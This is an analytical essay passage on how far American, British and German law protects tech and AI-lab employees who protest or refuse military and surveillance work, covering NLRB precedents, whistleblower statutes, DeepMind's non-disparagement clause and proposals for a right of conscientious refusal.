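A small group of workers may have leverage without thousands of signatures if the company depends on them. In 2018 nine influential Google engineers refused to build an "air gap", which physically separates a government customer's data from other machines. Google needed it to compete for secure contracts. Boag and colleagues cite reporting that other engineers could easily have built the feature. But Google valued the nine and hesitated because it did not want to alienate or bypass them.

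The best AI researchers are valued and hard to replace, but so far they have mostly acted one at a time. Andreas Kirsch, a researcher at DeepMind, resigned in October 2026, the same month as Liguori, and both left after Google had signed its agreement with the Pentagon. Kirsch told the BBC that Google seemed to have no right to control or veto how the Pentagon uses its AI. No group of researchers at a major AI laboratory has publicly threatened to leave together before the laboratory signed a military contract, so the weak results of petitions don't show that such a threat would fail.

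The Pentagon's reported wariness of Google after Maven also suggests that employees still have leverage. A supplier can lose business if customers think its employees might make it withdraw from a contract, even when its executives ignore those employees.

This kind of leverage can backfire. A company that wants to look dependable has a reason to accept looser terms, discipline protesters and announce its pride in military work. Google did all three between 2024 and 2026, although there is no evidence that the Pentagon's doubts were the reason. The customer can also protect itself by demanding a contract that the supplier cannot leave, as Israel reportedly did. Employees therefore benefit from a customer's doubts mainly before the contract is signed, when the customer may still choose a supplier whose staff are less likely to object.

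## How far the law protects employees who dissent

An American employer can usually dismiss people for any reason the law doesn't forbid. The First Amendment doesn't help an engineer fired for opposing a contract, because it restrains the government, not private companies such as Google. She needs a statute that covers what she did. Labour law protects some joint protest and whistleblower law protects some disclosures, but Congress wrote both to address other problems.

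### Protest for "mutual aid or protection"

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 lets employees of private companies act together for "mutual aid or protection", whether or not they have a union. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) enforces the Act.

The Act protects a dismissed protester only if she counts as an employee. It excludes supervisors, meaning anyone who uses independent judgment to hire, discipline or direct other staff, and the Supreme Court has also excluded managers who shape company policy. Jeff Dean and Caitlin Kalinowski would almost certainly have had no protection, so the Act gives the least protection to the senior people whose objections most worry a company. The protester must also have acted with colleagues or on their behalf. Signing a petition counts, but a purely personal refusal generally does not. Finally, she must have aimed to improve the position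 of employees and used acceptable means.

Whether the Act protects a protest about a company's customers usually depends on the protest's aim. The leading case, *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978), concerned a Texas paper company that stopped its workers from handing out a union newsletter. The newsletter criticised a presidential veto of a higher minimum wage and opposed an anti-union clause in the state constitution. The Supreme Court sided with the workers, although their employer controlled neither matter. But it added that the Act does not cover a protest whose link to the protesters' interests as employees is too "attenuated".

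The NLRB interpreted the Act broadly in two later cases. In *American Federation for Children* (2023), it ruled that employees may be helping themselves when they campaign for someone who is not currently a colleague, here a former co-worker waiting for a work permit. In 2024, it ruled that Home Depot could not make an employee remove "BLM", for Black Lives Matter, from a work apron. The message had grown out of group complaints about racism at that store, and the board said that one workplace objective is enough for protection even if other aims matter more. A federal appeals court refused to enforce the Home Depot ruling in 2025, on other grounds.

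Other decisions go against protesters. In 2012 the D.C. Circuit ruled that newspaper journalists had no protection when they campaigned mainly for control over what the paper printed, and that adding a wage claim to such a campaign does not make it protected. Barnes & Thornburg's *Does Labor Law Protect Employees Engaged in Political or Social Advocacy* describes a 2020 case in which the board's lawyers found no protection for a worker dismissed after lobbying a county council for police reform, because the cause had nothing to do with the job.

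### The Microsoft memorandum

In July 2026, the board's lawyers applied these precedents to a case involving a military customer. Microsoft had dismissed two employees over a Gaza protest at its headquarters, and the lawyers' memorandum, NLRB's *Microsoft Corporation, 19-CA-364190* (2026), concluded that the company had acted lawfully. The protest aimed to end Microsoft's ties with Israel, draw attention to Gaza and raise money for relief. The invitation linked to a toolkit, which linked to a months-old petition that demanded, among other things, safety for Palestinian, Arab and Muslim employees and their allies. The lawyers thought this connection between the protest and employees' safety was too indirect to give the two employees legal protection.

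The dismissed workers' side also argued that the Israeli contracts could damage Microsoft's reputation, then its profits, and finally its employees' pay. The lawyers rejected this too, because almost any business decision affects profits and so would come under the Act if they accepted the argument. They cited earlier rulings that the Act does not cover employees' attempts to influence a company's product or general direction.

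Such a memorandum does not bind the board (Decker, 2026, in the legal news summary *September 4, 2026*). It can still end a case, because only the board's general counsel can prosecute an employer under the Act and no court will review a decision not to prosecute. The present general counsel, Crystal Carey, wants the board to overturn the Home Depot ruling, according to Labor Relations Update's *When Is a Protest in the Workplace Not a Workplace Protest* (2026). She may well succeed. In August the Senate confirmed a third Republican member, which Law360's *Employment Authority* expected to lead to quick reversals of Biden-era rulings. The board made its first reversal in September.

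Whether the law protects dissent also depends on who is the labor board's general counsel. Google dismissed five activists in late 2019, some of whom had opposed its work for the border agency. Under President Trump, the board's lawyers decided that this opposition was unprotected. Bloomberg's *Biden Labor Board Counsel Revives Google Illegal Firing Claims* reports that the acting general counsel reversed that decision in 2021 and said Google had "arguably violated" the law by dismissing three of the activists. Google said they had searched for and shared confidential information. It settled with one employee in 2021 and the other four in 2022, so there was no ruling. Masmoudi (2022), in *Today's News & Commentary*, quotes Kathryn Spiers, one of the four, as saying that "there is no real recourse."

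Employees are more likely to be protected if they ask for something that concerns their own jobs. If they petition Google only to stop working for the Pentagon, the law probably doesn't protect them. They have a better claim if they petition Google to tell engineers what their work is for and to let them transfer without penalty, because assignments are an ordinary working condition. But the job-related demand has to be a real aim of the campaign, as the journalists learned.

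### Sit-ins, partial refusals and attacks on the product

Even employees campaigning for higher pay can lose legal protection because of the methods they use. The Supreme Court ruled in 1939 that a company could dismiss strikers who had occupied its buildings. In 1953 it allowed a television station to dismiss technicians who had handed out leaflets attacking its programmes without mentioning their pay dispute. An engineer who publicly calls her company's product dangerous takes a similar risk unless she connects the criticism to working conditions. Employees who leak information also risk dismissal. In March 2026 the board's lawyers approved the dismissal of an employee who had posted a password-protected link to a confidential internal meeting, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Loosening the Reins*.

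The rule on partial strikes is the most awkward for conscientious objectors. The Act protects employees who stop work altogether, but not those who keep working for pay while refusing some of their tasks. So an engineer who declines one surveillance project and carries on with everything else has less protection than a striker, even though she may seem more reasonable.

Under these rules, the Google employees who lost their jobs after the 2024 sit-ins against Project Nimbus have poor prospects. Claims Journal reported that about 50 people complained to the NLRB that Google had unfairly dismissed them or put them on leave. The NLRB's docket for *Google, LLC* (2024) does not name the protest, but its filing date of 29 April 2024 matches. In May 2026 the docket still listed the case as open, with no entry after the original charge, though it does not record every step. The board also listed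 a second retaliation charge, from June 2024, as open, which may or may not concern the sit-ins.

Two years is a long time to wait to get a job back. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) has been short of staff, and *Trump’s NLRB Doesn’t Want to Investigate Worker Complaints* (Boyle, 2026) criticised it for making complaints harder to file. If the board's lawyers treat the Google case like Microsoft's, they will dismiss it because the protest was about a customer. If they don't, Google can still cite the occupation of its offices in its defence.

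### Is the morality of the work a working condition?

Jacki Silbermann, writing as a Harvard law student in 2020, argued that the law defines working conditions too narrowly. The Act's wording is broad, but the courts chose to read it as protecting mainly material interests such as pay, hours and safety. Yet many technology workers regard the morality of their company's business as part of the job. An engineer whose navigation software becomes part of a weapon keeps the same desk and salary, but she could fairly say that her employer has changed the work it pays her to do.

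Employers reply that choosing customers is a management decision, and the Supreme Court has largely agreed. In *First National Maintenance* (1981), a cleaning company dropped a nursing home as a customer and dismissed the cleaners who worked there. The court ruled that the company had to bargain over the effects on the cleaners, such as severance pay, but not over the decision itself. If even people who lose their jobs cannot insist on bargaining over a customer, an engineer with a moral objection probably cannot either. The rule also makes practical sense, because employees disagree about morality, and a company that had to negotiate each sale with them could lose business to a faster competitor. Redmond (2026), of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, welcomed the Microsoft memorandum for denying blanket protection to protests about unrelated social causes.

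These are good reasons not to make companies bargain over which customers they serve, but they do little to justify letting companies dismiss employees who object. Congress could protect employees who petition against a contract while leaving management free to sign it. *Eastex* already separates the protection of employees from the employer's duty to bargain, since it protected workers who were campaigning for things their employer had no power to grant.

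### What a whistleblower may report

American whistleblower law is a collection of statutes on particular subjects, such as securities fraud and nuclear safety. The most relevant one here protects employees of defence contractors who report a violation of law related to a Pentagon contract, gross waste or mismanagement, an abuse of authority, or a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". It covers reports to Congress, an inspector general, certain Pentagon and law enforcement officials, a court or the employee's own management, but not to a journalist.

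The law would therefore protect an engineer who reported that the Pentagon was using Gemini to track Americans without a legally required warrant, but it usually would not protect one who objected to a lawful use she thought was wrong. An "any lawful use" clause makes her position worse because the contract contains no narrower limit for the customer to break. Her best chance of protection would be evidence of danger, such as test results showing that a model mistakes schools for military buildings, but it is uncertain whether "public health or safety" includes civilians in another country.

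California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the first American state law to specifically protect whistleblowers at companies that develop the most advanced AI models. It covers employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report violations of the act, or a specific and substantial danger arising from a "catastrophic risk", to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. The largest developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

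SB 53 is nearly useless to employees who object to a government contract because of how it defines catastrophic risk. The definition requires a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, and it excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government". A safety researcher at Google could use the law to report that Gemini might help a terrorist make a biological weapon, but not that the Pentagon might lawfully use Gemini to choose targets badly.

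The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a pending bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would go further. It would protect current and former staff who report violations of federal law involving AI, or a company's failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. Companies could not make employees sign these rights away. Employees could report such a danger even if it broke no law, which would help an engineer with evidence that a targeting model is unreliable, but not one who objects to a model that works as intended.

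Employees on classified projects have even fewer options. An engineer with a security clearance can take classified evidence to an inspector general or the congressional intelligence committees. If she gives it to a newspaper, she may go to prison, and American law does not recognise the public interest as a defence. The government can also suspend her clearance, which usually removes her from the project, and courts generally refuse to review the merits of such decisions. Colleagues without clearances can talk about the project, but they don't know what happens on it.

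### Google's lifetime ban on criticism

Sofia Liguori defied DeepMind's lifetime ban on criticism when she resigned. She had been ready for Google to fire her over her activism, but she told Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, that "being sued by Google is different".

Her resignation and another that month led colleagues in Britain to check their own contracts. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) relays a Washington Post report that dozens of DeepMind employees joined a discussion of the clause. One of them thought the clause was meant "to basically intimidate people", whether or not Google could enforce it.

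Google first said that new recruits would no longer face restrictions after leaving, but did not change existing contracts, according to International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026). Within days, an executive told British staff that Google would not enforce the clause against former employees who criticised the company.

OpenAI had made a similar retreat in May 2024, after journalists revealed that it could cancel the shares of departing employees who refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it. In both cases publicity worked faster than a lawsuit would have. But a promise not to enforce a clause is weaker than a change to the contract, which DeepMind was still considering in December. An English court might hold Google to its promise if a former employee had relied on it, but she would first have to defend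 a lawsuit, and fear of that keeps people quiet. The American labour board is unlikely to give employees much help on this point. In June 2026 its lawyers recommended dismissing charges against confidentiality and non-compete terms that bound former staff, as Reed Smith's *NLRB retreats on non-competes* reports.

### Britain

British law cancels any contract term that would stop a worker from making a protected disclosure. The worker must disclose information, and must reasonably believe that doing so is in the public interest and that the information tends to show a crime, a breach of a legal duty, a danger to health or safety, or one of a few other failings. The danger can be abroad and need not be illegal, so British law is broader than American law. Evidence that a model endangers civilians in Gaza could qualify, but an opinion that Google should not work for Israel would not. The law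 protects disclosures to the press only under strict conditions, and it does not protect anyone who commits a crime by disclosing information, for instance under the Official Secrets Act.

Britain also forbids employers to discriminate against people for their philosophical beliefs. A tribunal asks whether the belief is genuine, serious, coherent and worthy of respect in a democratic society. Judges accepted a belief about climate change in 2009, and pacifism would very likely qualify too. DeepMind could not lawfully dismiss an employee for being a pacifist, but it might still lawfully require her to do military work if it had a legitimate reason and no reasonable way to excuse her.

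Union recognition would not give DeepMind's staff a right to bargain over customers, and strike law has a similar limit. A union that calls a strike is protected from lawsuits only if the dispute is wholly or mainly about matters such as pay, conditions, dismissals or the allocation of work. In 1977 a broadcasting union threatened to stop the BBC from transmitting the FA Cup final to apartheid South Africa. The Court of Appeal ruled this was not a trade dispute, but Lord Denning suggested it might have become one if the union had first asked for a contract term excusing its members from working on broadcasts to South Africa.

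DeepMind's union has made a demand of that kind by asking for an individual right to refuse work on moral grounds. Relying on this demand alone would be risky. In a 1982 case, one of the law lords, then Britain's highest judges, said that a union cannot turn an unrelated dispute into one about working conditions just by demanding a suitable clause. The union would have to show that its members really want the right to refuse, and are not simply using it to attack the Pentagon contract.

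### Germany

German employees have more power inside their companies. They can elect a works council, whose consent the company needs for certain decisions about working hours, workplace rules and technology that monitors staff. In larger firms, a committee chosen by the council has a right to information about the company's finances and production plans, but these rights don't let the council veto the company's choice of customers.

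Employees also elect half the supervisory board of a German company with more than 2,000 workers, and a third if it has between 500 and 2,000. This board appoints the top managers and can require them to get its approval for important transactions, so employee representatives may get a vote on a large military contract. They cannot win that vote alone. Even when they hold half the seats, the shareholders' side can choose the chair, who breaks ties. The board of a German subsidiary also cannot decide what its parent company sells in California.

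German law gives individual objectors more protection. In 1989 the Federal Labour Court considered the case of doctors at a drug company who refused to work on an anti-nausea drug. The drug was meant for cancer patients, but it might also have helped soldiers with radiation sickness keep fighting in a nuclear war. The court ruled that an employer must take an employee's conscience into account when assigning work. It asked whether the employee should have foreseen the conflict when taking the job, whether the employer urgently needed that person for the task, and whether similar conflicts were likely to recur. If no other suitable work exists, the employer may still dismiss the objector.

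An AI researcher is in much the same position as those doctors. Someone who joined DeepMind before 2025, when Google still promised not to build AI for weapons, could argue that she had no reason to expect military work, but someone who joined after the Pentagon deal could not. The company may also have no other suitable work for a researcher who objects to every improvement to Gemini.

### A right to refuse, on the model of medicine

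Some laws already let medical staff refuse particular work. Under Britain's Abortion Act of 1967, nobody has to take part in an abortion against their conscience, except to save a woman's life or prevent grave permanent injury. In the United States, the Church Amendments, which Congress began passing in 1973, forbid many federally funded institutions from punishing staff who refuse to assist with abortions or sterilisations. The amendments also protect staff who have lawfully performed these procedures.

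Some people want the law to give engineers a similar right to refuse weapons or surveillance work without losing their jobs. In *Ethics in Engineering*, first published in 1983, Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger defended a limited right to turn down assignments on serious moral grounds, depending on whether the employer could reasonably offer other work. A statute could also ban retaliation and give employees a right to know what a project is for, since they cannot object to a purpose they don't know about.

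American law already gives religious objectors some protection. Employers must accommodate them unless doing so would impose a substantial cost, and federal guidelines extend this to moral convictions held as strongly as religious ones, though not to political opinions. In 1981 the Supreme Court ruled for Eddie Thomas, a Jehovah's Witness who had quit an Indiana foundry after it moved him to making tank turrets. Thomas had been willing to make steel that might end up in weapons, and the court said that judges should not decide whether the line he drew was reasonable. But the case concerned only unemployment benefits, and Thomas did not get his job back.

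The hardest part of writing a law that lets engineers refuse military or surveillance work is deciding who takes part in that work. In 2014 Britain's Supreme Court ruled against two senior midwives in Glasgow who did not want to supervise colleagues caring for abortion patients, holding that the right to refuse covers only hands-on participation. By that standard, an engineer could refuse to install Gemini in a targeting system, but a researcher could not refuse to train the model. A law broad enough to protect the researcher would cover nearly everyone who works on Gemini, and an employer could hardly reassign them all.

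Critics also worry about which objections the law would protect. A general right would let an engineer refuse to build software for a fertility clinic or a refugee charity. Limiting the right to weapons and surveillance work would avoid that, but lawmakers would then have to explain why objections to that work deserve protection when others do not. One answer is that the work can kill people or take away their freedom. Another is that refusing it rarely harms the customer much, because the Pentagon can find other engineers more easily than a patient in a small town can find another doctor.

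Defence companies have a stronger objection. Somebody who joins Anduril knows that it makes weapons, and a small firm could fail if half its engineers refused to work on its only product. Under the German test, courts deal with this by considering what the employee should have expected. A law could also exempt companies whose main business is defence. The right would then apply mainly at general technology companies that take on military work later, where employees most need it. Those companies might respond by hiring fewer people who seem likely to object, and rejected candidates would struggle to prove it.

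Officials would also fear mass refusals in a war. Lawmakers could model an exception on the Abortion Act's emergency rule, covering work needed urgently to save lives, such as repairing a missile defence system during an attack. They would have to define an emergency narrowly, or the Pentagon could declare one whenever engineers refused.
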